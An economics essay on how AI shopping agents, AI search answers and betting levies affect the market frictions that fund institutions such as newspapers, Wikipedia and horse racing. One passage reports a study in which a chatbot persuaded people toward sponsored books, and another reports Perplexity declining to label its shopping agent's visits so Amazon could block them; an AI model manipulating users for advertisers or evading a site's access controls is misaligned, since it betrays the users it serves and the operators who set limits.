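Experiments can test whether agents use the extra choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a simulated market in which AI models played both the customers' assistants and the businesses. In one version, 100 customers wanted meals from 300 Mexican restaurants, and each asked for one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music or outdoor seating. The assistants could search, send messages, receive offers and pay.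 A meal was worth twice the average price of the dishes if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise. The researchers measured the total value customers received minus what they paid.

When the search tool returned the three most suitable restaurants, the best models did well, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search tool, the leading commercial models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

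The researchers then raised the number of search results from three to 100. The customers' gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. This contradicts Stigler's account, in which more quotations can only help. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they could see. All of them tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a restaurant 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

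Bansal and colleagues think the fall may come from the models' limits and the design of their market, so it may not last. Today's agents are much more capable than those of 2025, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how they would behave. The experiment still shows that the usual forecast assumes agents will compare the offers available to them. An agent that could get 100 quotations but takes the first puts no more pressure on sellers than a person who does the same, and sellers keep their rent.

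Product order also mattered in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sales tactics affect AI shoppers. Over 14,976 trials, the agents chose the first product shown 56.3 per cent of the time, and about 65 per cent when the products were otherwise similar. An agent that ignored order would choose the first of two products half the time.

The audit also measures how much more a seller using each tactic could charge and still have an even chance of the sale. For a pair of headphones, an appeal to authority let a seller charge 19.8 per cent more with GPT-4o, 8.4 per cent more with GPT-4o mini and 1.6 per cent more with Claude Sonnet. When two products were identical except that one cost 10 per cent more, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet bought the more expensive one 1 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o mini did so 35 per cent of the time.

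These results count against Shahidi and colleagues' expectation that agents would largely ignore the nudges and puffery that work on people. They also show that the choice of model matters a great deal. Shahidi and colleagues think companies may offer a limited free agent alongside a paid one. If the free one shopped like GPT-4o mini, its users would keep paying some of the rent that other people's agents avoided.

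### Selling the agent's attention

If the order in which products are listed affects what an agent buys, whoever controls the list can charge sellers for placement. Candelas, Immorlica and Lucier (2026), in *Subsidizing Sequential Search*, model a market where sellers pay for the computing an agent uses to examine their products. These payments can help buyers, because a seller's willingness to pay indicates how likely its product is to suit them. Suppose a sale earns the seller $20 and an examination costs $1. A seller whose product suits 60 per cent of buyers expects to earn $12 from being examined and will pay, but one whose product suits 2 per cent expects to earn 40 cents and won't. The agent can therefore start with the sellers who pay most and skip those who pay nothing.

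These payments don't help the agent tell the best sellers apart. A payment can't exceed the cost of the examination, so if that cost is a dollar, sellers whose products suit 60 per cent of buyers and those whose products suit 90 per cent may both pay the full dollar. Candelas and colleagues then add a monopoly platform, from which sellers buy the tokens that pay for these examinations. The platform makes the most profit by setting a price low enough to draw in more sellers and push the best ones into paying the maximum. Agents then examine more products than is worthwhile for society. Buyers don't lose, since sellers are paying, but part of the sellers' surplus goes to the platform.

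The result that buyers don't lose may not hold in real markets, because sellers in the basic model choose how much to pay for attention but not what to charge for their products. Real sellers would probably try to recover the fee by raising their prices, and buyers would then pay some of it.

A company can also influence the conversation itself. Shahidi and colleagues think that many agents may be free and carry advertising, as search engines do. Salvi and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people chose eBooks, some of them sponsored titles picked at random. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that a chatbot that tried to persuade people got many more of them to choose a sponsored book than a prominent place in ordinary search results did. The researchers also let people choose between keeping the book and taking $1, and found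 no significant difference between the groups. People may have been about as happy with the books they were steered to, or the $1 offer may be too crude a test to detect a difference. Either way, the chatbot changed what people chose, and an advertiser would pay for that.

### Shops that refuse agents

A retailer can also keep the friction by blocking agents. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that by November 2026 some online shops accepted them and others, including Amazon, blocked them. Amazon has its own agents, including Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, which buys from other brands' websites. Shahidi and colleagues compare a shop's own agent to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. It is convenient and suited to the shop, but it may steer customers towards what the shop wants to sell. An agent the customer brings can compare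 shops.

The leading court case concerns an agent of that second sort. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out.

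On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. According to *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026), the assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity, whose computers send back instructions on where to click, and only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The court held that the law punishes a person who gains access without permission, and that the one gaining access here is the shopper, because the assistant is a tool and not a person. Perplexity had compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at the checkout, and Amazon had replied that it does far more. The judges did not settle that dispute, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

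Amazon tried again to block Perplexity, but on 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has gone back to the district court.

The ruling is a narrow victory for agents. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and an agent that contacts a shop directly from its maker's computers might be treated differently. They also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service, as LinkedIn did against hiQ Labs, a company that copied public profiles from its site. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that hiQ had not broken the hacking law by copying the profiles, but LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ.

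Even without a lawsuit, a shop can use software to detect and slow down agents. These measures are also a search cost. If enough large shops adopt them, a customer's agent will be able to search only part of the market, and the shops it can't reach will face less pressure to cut their prices.

### When the rent disappears and when it moves

When a market friction funds an institution, it matters greatly to the institution who ends up with the money. In the earlier example, a washing machine costs the shop $100 and sells for $200. Suppose the shop gives a tenth of its margin to a local orchestra. If agents compare every shop, the price falls to $105. If instead the company that owns the most popular agent charges the shop $70 per sale to appear first, the price falls only to $195.

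| Invented case | Buyer saves | Agent's owner gets | Shop keeps, before its gift | Orchestra gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $0 | $0 | $100 | $10.00 |
| Rent abolished | $95 | $0 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Rent moved | $5 | $70 | $25 | $2.50 |

The orchestra loses most of its income in both cases. In the funding identity, the first loss comes from a fall in the margin m. The second comes mostly from a fall in the share s, because the agent's owner passes nothing on to the orchestra.

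If the rent has gone into lower prices, thousands of households are each a little better off. A council could still support the orchestra out of general taxes, but it would have to persuade those households to pay openly for something they used to fund without noticing. If the rent has instead moved to a single company that collects $70 on every machine, a legislature that wanted to keep the orchestra could require that company to hand over $10 of the $70.

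When classified advertising left newspapers, some of the revenue moved to websites for jobs, cars and homes, where a levy could have taxed it. Craigslist also replaced some paid notices with free ones, on which a levy would have raised nothing.

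## AI answers and the visits that support news and reference sites

A search for information used to end on a website other than the search engine's. A parent who wanted to know whether the school board had moved the start of term would type the question into Google and open the local paper's report from a page of links. The parent would see a few advertisements there, might sign up for a newsletter and, after more visits, might buy a subscription. Wikipedia shows no advertising, but a few of the readers who clicked through corrected a mistake, and some of them became regular editors.

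An AI Overview, the AI-written answer that Google shows above its search results, breaks this chain just before the click. The parent reads the new date and closes the window. The paper has still paid a reporter to sit through the board meeting, and Google's answer may draw on the report and link to it, but the parent never sees the paper's advertisements. In the funding identity, this lowers V, the volume of trade. This loss of readers differs from the effect of Craigslist, which took the newspaper's advertisers but left it most of its readers.

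Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimate that a publisher earns $8.99 to $30.81 in advertising per thousand page views, assuming about five advertisements per page and average market prices. A site that loses a million single-page visits a month therefore loses roughly $9,000 to $31,000 a month in advertising. Subscriptions can matter more. A new subscriber paying $100 a year brings in as much as the advertisements on roughly 3,200 to 11,100 page views, and a site can't win that subscriber if the person never visits.

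### Hiding the overviews from searchers

The best evidence on clicks lost to AI answers comes from a randomised experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their Google searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension also deleted each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest were sent to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search page.

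Google produced an overview for about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made an average of 0.38 organic clicks (clicks on unpaid links to outside sites), while people whose overview the extension had hidden made 0.61. The overview therefore cut organic clicks by 38 per cent or, equivalently, hiding it raised them by about 60 per cent. A later summary by Agarwal and Sen puts the fall at 39.8 per cent. With the overview shown, 72 per cent of searches ended with no organic click, compared with 54 per cent when it was hidden.

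Two checks support the result. On searches for which Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), as expected if the extension changed nothing else. The groups also searched about equally often, roughly 100 times each in two weeks, so there is no sign that the convenience of overviews led people to search more, which would have made up for some of the lost clicks.

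Publishers care about visitors from all searches, including those that produced no overview. Across all searches, clicks fell 19 per cent, from 0.64 to 0.52 per search. The average per person fell about 15 per cent. These declines will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

Nearly all the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. There, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Lower down, people clicked just as often with an overview as without. But Google chooses the position and may put overviews at the top when a short answer can settle the question, so the experiment doesn't prove that moving them down would bring the clicks back.

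People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with Google than people who didn't, and found information no easier to get. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that overviews divert traffic without a measurable benefit to users. That is a fair reading of the survey, but the survey was a crude measure. Over 95 per cent of participants either noticed no change in their search pages or weren't sure, and someone who saved ten seconds on each of 40 searches could easily give the same score out of five as someone who didn't.

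The participants were also paid online survey takers who browse in Chrome on a desktop computer. The experiment left out phone searches, where an overview fills more of the screen.

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, fewer than in either of the other groups. Many dropped out or installed other software to avoid AI Mode, and those who stayed rated their searches about a point lower out of five. Because of the dropouts, the groups are no longer comparable, so the click figure is only weak evidence of what would happen if Google made AI Mode standard.

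### The same Wikipedia article in three languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied how Google's AI Overviews affected Wikipedia. Google made the overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 and began to bring them to the European Union only in early 2025. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions live mostly in Europe. The researchers therefore compared English articles with their German and French versions from December 2023 to December 2024, using nearly 500,000 pairs in German and 531,000 in French.

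The method is the difference-in-differences that Seamans and Zhu applied to Craigslist. In the German comparison, the average English article's monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 afterwards, or 15.7 per cent. Visits to the German versions fell from 624 to 557, or 10.8 per cent. The English articles kept 84.3 per cent of their search visits and the German ones 89.2 per cent, and the ratio of the two gives a relative fall of 5.45 per cent. The comparison with French gives 4.82 per cent. Together the estimates imply about 100 million fewer search visits to English Wikipedia each month.

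About two-thirds of the English fall therefore also occurred in German, where overviews can't have caused much of it. The rest is the effect of overviews only if the editions would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that their result holds if some unrelated cause moved the editions apart after May 2024 by up to 40 per cent of the largest such shift before then (35 per cent for French). A larger shift could erase the result, so it is noticeably less secure than the experiment's.

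An older figure of about 15 per cent is still cited, including in Peyronnet's *When Search Eats the Web* (2026). Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's version of 27 October 2026 gives the lower estimates. It also reports a fall of 16.5 per cent in a comparison with Japanese articles, but that comparison covers only the first few months, and the researchers use it only to confirm the direction of the change.

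A 5 per cent fall in visits to English Wikipedia is compatible with a 38 per cent fall in clicks when an overview appears, because only some searches show one. Suppose that only readers in the United States, 40 per cent of the total, saw overviews, that these appeared on 18 per cent of searches, as outside audits estimated, and that each one cut clicks by 38 per cent. English Wikipedia would then lose 0.40 × 0.18 × 0.38, or 2.7 per cent, of its search visits. If overviews appeared on 42 per cent of searches, as Agarwal and Sen observed in 2026, the loss would be 6.4 per cent. The measured falls lie between these two figures.

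### Chatbots and the visits they send

Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of Google does not see a page of search results. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) measured how often people visit other websites from ChatGPT, using records of US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link to another site in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and after 31.1 per cent of Google queries. Three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT visited no outside site from it in those ten months.

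The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because a session is a whole conversation and a query is one search. If a conversation replaces three searches, each with a 31.1 per cent chance of a click, those searches would have produced at least one visit about two-thirds of the time, and the published gap is too small. But many conversations, such as asking ChatGPT to shorten a cover letter, replace no search. Shi and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing sessions and queries that took place during similar browsing, and the gap stayed at about 33 percentage points.

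Sites that depend on advertising also received a smaller share of referrals from ChatGPT than from Google, by 27.5 percentage points. Reference sites, software tools, academic publishers and developer sites received larger shares from ChatGPT.

Households that took up ChatGPT searched more on Google, Bing and Yahoo for the first few weeks and then less, by about 39 per cent after roughly five months. But they chose when to start, and another change in their lives, such as the end of a job hunt, could explain part of the drop. A cleaner test uses 5 February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Conventional searches showed no detectable change across all the affected households, but fell by 3.7 a week, or 36 per cent, among those that had searched little before. The data stop in July 2025, and ChatGPT use has grown a great deal since. In November 2026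 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that triggered a web search.

The results of these studies differ mostly because each counts something different:

| Comparison | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overview shown or hidden | Clicks per search, only where Google produced an overview | 38% fewer |
| Overview shown or hidden | Clicks per search, all searches | 19% fewer |
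| English Wikipedia against German and French | Visits from all search engines, all countries | 5.45% and 4.82% fewer |
| ChatGPT against Google | Sessions or queries that lead to a visit | 5.4% against 31.1% |

### How much traffic publishers have lost

Chartbeat, whose software counts page views for publishers around the world, has the broadest figures. According to its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), page views from Google Search fell 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. Views from all sources fell only 6 per cent, from an average of 7.64 billion a week in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled, but chatbots together still supplied less than 1 per cent of page views.

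The fall in search traffic then got steeper. Google Search referrals dropped 40 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the rate of the year before, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. Search supplied 12 per cent of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21 per cent a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, pointed out that a smaller share alone does not prove that search sent fewer readers, because other sources might have grown. But Rijo also reported that overall traffic held steady, which means that page views from search fell by about 43 per cent, close to the separate estimate of 40 per cent.

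Search traffic has fallen most at small publishers, by 60 per cent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, compared with 47 per cent at medium-sized sites and 22 per cent at those with more than 100,000. Chartbeat labels these as changes over one year, but Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) describes them as changes over two, so the ranking by size is more certain than the speed of the decline. Many local news sites would fall in the smallest group.

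The size of the fall in Google traffic to publishers depends a good deal on the starting date. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, reported a one-third fall in the year to November 2025 but only a 21 per cent fall since May 2023. Google's referrals must therefore have risen by nearly a fifth in the first year and a half, including six months in which Americans had AI overviews. Any comparison that starts in 2024, a year of big elections, measures the fall from a peak.

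Figures for the largest American news sites look worse than Chartbeat's totals. Tobitt (2026), *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third*, published in the trade magazine Press Gazette, uses estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. These count visits, each of which may include several page views. The 50 biggest sites had 4.9 billion visits in July 2024 and 3.1 billion in July 2026, a fall of 37 per cent. But July 2024 was an unusual month, in which Joe Biden left the presidential race and a gunman shot at Donald Trump, so an ordinary July would look low by comparison. Measured from July 2023, when the sites had 4 billion visits, the fall is about 22 per cent. A similar chart in Flynn and Fischer (2026), *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, shows a fall of 30 per cent from November 2024, the month of the election, to August 2026.

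### Visits that did not come from search

AI answers might explain the 42 per cent fall in search visits to the 50 sites, but nearly two-thirds of the visits the sites lost came from other sources. Search supplied about 32 per cent of all their visits in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2026. Multiplying total visits by those shares gives a fall in search visits from about 1.6 billion to 0.9 billion, and a fall in all other visits from about 3.3 billion to 2.2 billion. These figures are rough because the shares are averages across sites, but no correction would make search responsible for most of the loss.

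Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that publishers had been losing direct visitors and people who search for a publication by name for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. But Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reported that direct visits to sites in Chartbeat's network grew, as did clicks between pages of the same site and visits from emails and messaging apps. Both can be true, since Chartbeat's customers include thousands of smaller sites outside the United States. Among the 20 largest American news sites, direct visits made up a bigger share of traffic at 11, but total traffic is much smaller, so the number of direct visits may still have fallen. Some readers have moved to social media and to individual writers. Visits to Substack, which hosts newsletters, nearly tripled in three years.

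People were already clicking less before Google introduced AI overviews. The share of Google searches that ended without a click rose from 49 per cent in 2019 to 60 per cent in 2024 and 68 per cent in early 2026, according to The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026). The yearly rise roughly doubled after 2024, so overviews may have sped up the existing trend.

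In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews removed between 15 and 19 per cent of clicks across all searches. As a rough estimate, that would explain less than half of the 40 per cent fall in visits from Google, even if the whole effect had come within the single year that Chartbeat measured. The rest would have to come from overviews appearing more often, AI Mode, chatbots, changes in Google's ranking and a quieter news year, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

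In a survey of 280 media leaders in 51 countries, respondents forecast a 43 per cent fall in search referrals over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The forecast is better evidence of how publishers will budget than of what readers will do, and editors who expect to lose income may cut reporters before they lose it.

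### Google's defence of overviews

Google says overviews help websites because they make searching easier, so people search more, and because they link to useful pages, so the visitors who do click are more valuable. Agarwal and Sen's data support none of these claims. People did not search more, and links inside overviews produced about 8 per cent of all clicks. Visitors who arrived from a page with an overview stayed no longer, and were no less likely to leave at once, than visitors from a page without one. Abu-Fadel also cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,000 searches, in which only 1 per cent ended with a click on a source that an overview had cited.

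Google has a better argument in the history of Google News. Publishers complained about that too, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note in their review of earlier research that traffic to Spanish publishers fell when it closed in Spain. Its headlines evidently sent newspapers more readers than they kept away. That precedent is weaker for overviews, because an answer often satisfies a reader who would have clicked on a headline. Still, some sites do gain. Another study in the same review found that Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after exposure to overviews. Google's overviews cite Reddit unusually often, and Google and Reddit have a data-sharing agreement.

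Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on sponsored links, although they measured this less precisely. Google therefore seems to have kept its advertising income from searches while the sites below the overviews lost theirs. Google has also begun to sell advertisements inside overviews. Most of the value of the lost visits seems to have gone to searchers, who save time, and to Google.

### Sites that need contributors more than advertisers

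Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that the missing visits would cost Wikipedia $11 million to $37 million a year if it sold advertising at ordinary rates. It sells none, so the missing visits don't directly affect its budget. But volunteers write its articles, and almost all of them started as readers. Between 70 and 80 per cent of its traffic starts from a search engine, and one search can lead a reader to several more pages, so each lost visit also means fewer views of other articles and fewer chances that a reader will fix a mistake.

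Research on Wikipedia suggests that people contribute more when they have a larger audience, so a loss of readers may also reduce editing. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, newer popular articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write lost more readers than other articles, but the evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. A small core of editors might carry on for years with fewer readers, so a shortage might not appear until they retire and too few newcomers have replaced them.

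Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, faces a more direct loss. A programmer with an unfamiliar error message used to look for it there and, if nobody had asked before, post the question. The answers then stayed online for everyone with the same problem. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets a private answer that adds nothing to the site. Two studies in Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's review found that participation fell after ChatGPT's launch and that people posted fewer questions. The loss would matter more if the missing questions concerned new software than if they mostly repeated questions the site had already answered.

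Many open-source projects give their software away and make money, if at all, from people who come to read the instructions. Suppose a small team publishes a free charting tool and advertises a paid version beside the manual. Of every 1,000 readers, five buy the paid version for $200 each, and that $1,000 pays for the free tool's upkeep. If programmers start having an AI assistant read the manual and write the code, the tool may gain users even as the manual loses half its human readers. The team would then lose $500 for every 1,000 readers it used to have.

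Shi and colleagues' data are somewhat encouraging for these projects. When people used ChatGPT while browsing developer sites, 13.6 per cent of sessions led to an outside visit, the highest rate of any category, and developer sites received a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's. However, a larger share of far fewer visits can still leave these sites with less traffic, and the data come from before AI agents did much of the programming themselves.

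### A model of answers that wear out their sources

A search engine's answers depend on sources, so an engine that takes away its sources' income may eventually damage its own answers. Peyronnet's *When Search Eats the Web* models this feedback mathematically. It treats all the web pages that AI companies' software can read as a shared stock, like fish in the open sea. Each search engine can take from the stock without having to pay to maintain it.

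The engine keeps a fraction e of each page's value and sends the rest to the publisher as visits. At e = 0 it is an ordinary search engine, and at e = 1 nobody clicks through to the page. Publishers differ in quality, θ, from 0 to 1. A publisher earns r(1 − e)θ if it lets the engine read its pages and ωθ − κ if it blocks the engine. Here r is the value of search visits, ω is the value of subscriptions, licences and direct readers, and κ is the fixed cost of blocking.

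Peyronnet's worked example sets r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.3. If the engine keeps 80 per cent of the value, the best publisher earns 0.2 by staying and 0.3 by leaving, so it leaves. A publisher of middling quality (θ = 0.5) earns 0.1 by staying and nothing by leaving, so it stays. The best sources leave first because better work earns more elsewhere, while the cost of leaving is the same for everyone. No publisher leaves until the engine's share reaches 70 per cent.

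Two other things happen as e rises. Publishers who stay earn less and so produce fewer new pages. They also turn to material that dates quickly, such as live scores, because an engine can summarise a lasting explainer more completely, and the average page then loses its value sooner. The stock settles at a size where new pages just replace what has gone stale. With Peyronnet's numbers, the sizes are:

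| Share of value the engine keeps (e) | Rate of renewal | Rate of decay | Size of the stock, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 33% |
| 0.74 and above | 0.12 or less | 0.12 or more | 0 |

The stock shrinks gradually for most of the range and then vanishes once decay overtakes renewal, at about e = 0.738.

A single engine that optimized for the long run would take only 0.54, because taking more would damage its own supply. Competition makes restraint harder, because an engine that holds back bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with its rivals. Two engines that optimized for the long run would each take 0.62, five would take 0.69 and fifty would take 0.72, approaching the point of collapse. A large enough group of engines that optimized only for today's answers would take everything.

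Peyronnet chose the numbers to illustrate the mathematics and did not estimate them from data, so the 0.738 threshold does not show how close the real web is to such a threshold. The experiment's 15 to 19 per cent fall in clicks does not measure e, because e also includes value that an engine keeps when the reader does click.

Several of the model's assumptions make collapse more likely. It treats search visits as the only source of funding for new pages, which leaves out volunteers, donations, public broadcasters and subscribers who support a newspaper regardless of search traffic. It also assumes that AI can't improve the pages and that no engine pays for what it uses. Some engines now sign licences, and Peyronnet lists such payments among the ways to sustain the stock. Joshua Gans reached a more hopeful result in a 2024 model where AI takes over the easy contributions and learns from the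 rest, which can raise overall quality.

Some evidence supports the prediction that the best sites leave first. About 25 per cent of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI companies' crawlers, compared with about 10 per cent of the top million. But popularity is only a rough measure of quality, and large sites may restrict crawlers more often because they have more lawyers.

Peyronnet's model is too optimistic in assuming that publishers start producing again as soon as the money returns. Because of that assumption, the stock recovers when engines take less, as long as it hasn't crossed the threshold. A newspaper that has closed its council desk would have to hire a reporter, give them time to get to know the officials, and win back readers who had stopped looking for council news.

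## Betting margins and the funding of horse racing

British horse racing has a legal claim on bookmakers' profits, whereas a publisher that loses readers to AI answers has no automatic claim on Google's income. American racing takes a share of the money bet before winners are paid. In both countries, losing bettors pay for much of the prize money, and many of them never visit a racecourse.

Both arrangements need bettors to accept odds that are worse than fair. Suppose a horse has a one-in-five chance of winning. Fair odds are 4-1, because a £10 bet then wins £40 one time in five and loses £10 the other four times. If a bookmaker offers 3.2-1, a winning bet makes only £32, and the bettor loses an average of £1.60 on each £10 bet. Bettors may knowingly pay some of that £1.60 for an afternoon's entertainment. But a rival may be offering 3.6-1, which would halve the average loss to 80p, and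 a bettor who doesn't compare odds loses the other 80p because of a friction.

### The British levy

Parliament created the horserace betting levy in 1961, when betting shops opened and racecourses expected to lose spectators to them. Bookmakers now pay 10 per cent of their annual gross profit on British racing above £500,000. Gross profit here means stakes minus winnings paid out, with no deduction for wages or rent. A bookmaker with a gross profit of £20.5 million owes £2 million, even if its other costs leave it with a loss.

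The levy raised £108.9 million in the year to March 2025, according to the Horserace Betting Levy Board, which collects and spends it (HBLB, 2025). The rate is 10 per cent of gross win above a threshold, which implies £1.089 billion of gross win above it. Bettors therefore lost at least that much on British races in the year, and racing received about 10p of each pound they lost above the threshold. The law fixes s, the share passed on in the funding identity, so a bookmaker can't choose to keep more of the profit, as a newspaper's owner could.

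Of the board's grants, £66.9 million went to prize money and £19.4 million to regulation and integrity, such as policing races for cheating. Another £7.9 million went to training, the rehoming of retired racehorses and other causes, and £2.3 million, about 2 per cent of the money, went to veterinary research. The research comes closest to a public good in the strict sense, since any horse owner can use a finding about an infectious disease.

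A compulsory charge raises money only from the trade the law covers. Online bookmakers based abroad were outside the levy until 2017, when a reform extended it to bets that people in Great Britain place with them. Since then the annual yield has ranged from £83 million, in a year when the pandemic stopped racing for two months, to about £110 million in 2025/26, according to HBLB's *Levy Yield of Around £110m Expected For 2025/26* (2026).

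In the 2017 reform, the government also promised a further review by April 2024. The gambling minister, Twycross (2026), announced the outcome in March 2026 in *Conclusion of the 2024 Horserace Betting Levy Review*. The government left the rate at 10 per cent because gambling taxes had just changed and it wanted to give bookmakers stability. It also declined to extend the levy to bets on overseas races, on the grounds that the levy and commercial deals between the racing and betting industries were enough. Bookmakers therefore have a reason to promote other products. If a customer loses £10 on a British race, the bookmaker owes £1 in levy, but if the customer loses it on an overseas race or a football match, the bookmaker owes no levy.

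### Why the levy rose while betting fell

Bettors have been staking less on each British race for several years, but the levy has kept rising. HBLB's figures allow a rough estimate of how bookmakers' margins changed. The table sets 2021/22 at 100 and assumes the number of races stayed about the same.

| Levy year | Levy yield | Yield index | Turnover per race, index | Implied margin, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
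| 2021/22 | £97m | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2022/23 | £100m | 103 | 95 | 108 |
| 2023/24 | £105m | 108 | 88 | 123 |
| 2024/25 | £109m | 112 | 81 | 139 |
| 2025/26 | about £110m | 113 | 80 | about 141 |

Bookmakers apparently kept about 40% more of each pound staked in 2025/26 than four years earlier. Luck explains part of this, because bookmakers win more when favourites lose. The Horserace Betting Levy Board (HBLB) attributed some of the 2024/25 rise to unexpectedly high profits in February and March 2025. But luck should even out over time, and the implied margin rose every year.

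A change in who bets could also raise the average margin. Suppose ten casual bettors stake £100 each and lose 15 per cent, while one careful bettor stakes £1,000 and loses 2 per cent. The bookmaker wins £170 on £2,000, a margin of 8.5 per cent. If the careful bettor leaves, turnover halves but gross win falls only to £150, and the margin becomes 15 per cent. Gross win would rise only if the remaining customers lost more, through poorer odds or riskier bets.

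Bettors might leave for several reasons unrelated to AI. British bookmakers now check whether some customers can afford their losses, and people who dislike handing over bank statements may stop betting or use an unlicensed site. HBLB reports concern about growing black-market betting, which pays no levy. Bookmakers also close or limit the accounts of customers who win. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the lost turnover each cause explains. However, bookmakers' margins have risen, whereas AI agents would lower them by finding bettors better odds.

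The levy's yield has risen in cash terms, but UK consumer prices rose by more than 13 per cent over the four years, so the levy buys less than it did. The board doubts that gross win can hold up if turnover keeps falling. By March 2025 it had built up reserves of £58.7 million, well above its target range of £25 million to £35 million.

### Prize money from American pools

Most American racing bets go into pari-mutuel pools. The operator adds up all the stakes on a race, removes a fixed cut called the takeout, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. If the pool is $100,000 and the takeout is 17 per cent, winners share $83,000. A winning horse that drew a quarter of the money pays $0.83 ÷ 0.25, or $3.32, for each dollar bet on it. Without the takeout it would pay $4.

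The takeout pays for the racecourse and for purses (prize money). It is high, though state law limits it. Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019), in *Parallax and Tax*, found rates of 15 to 21 per cent on simple bets and 12 to 31 per cent on "exotic" bets such as the exacta, which requires naming the first two horses in order. Bookmakers typically keep about 9 per cent of winnings on American team sports.

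A rival can't undercut the takeout within the same betting pool, because everyone who bets there pays into the same fund. The takeout is therefore safer than a newspaper's classified rates were, but it applies only to money that people choose to bet in the pool.

### The favourite-longshot bias

A dollar bet on a longshot, a horse with little chance of winning, loses far more on average than a dollar bet on a favourite. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. If every bettor judged horses correctly and cared only about money, a dollar on any horse would lose the same amount on average. Green and colleagues measured the bias over 17 months between 2016 and 2018 at 30 North American tracks, using 238,297 starts in 30,631 races.

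| Final odds | Average return on a $1 win bet |
|---|---|
| 1-1 (even money) | 85 cents |
| 20-1 | 71 cents |
| 30-1 | 63 cents |
| 50-1 | 53 cents |

The bias was severe at some tracks and absent at others. The usual explanations, that bettors enjoy risk or overrate small chances, do not easily explain this difference, because bettors' psychology presumably does not vary that much between tracks. Green and colleagues looked instead at the morning line, the odds that a track's oddsmaker publishes before betting opens. Its stated purpose is to predict the final odds, and it has no formal effect on payouts.

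Morning lines overstated the chances of weak horses and understated those of strong ones. A horse listed at 30-1 has an implied chance of winning of about 3 per cent, but only 83 of 7,869 such horses won, or 1.1 per cent. Horses listed at 1-1 had an implied chance of about 40 per cent and won 56 per cent of the time. Tracks with the most misleading morning lines also had the most biased final odds. The correlation between the size of the morning-line error and bettors' average returns was −0.63.

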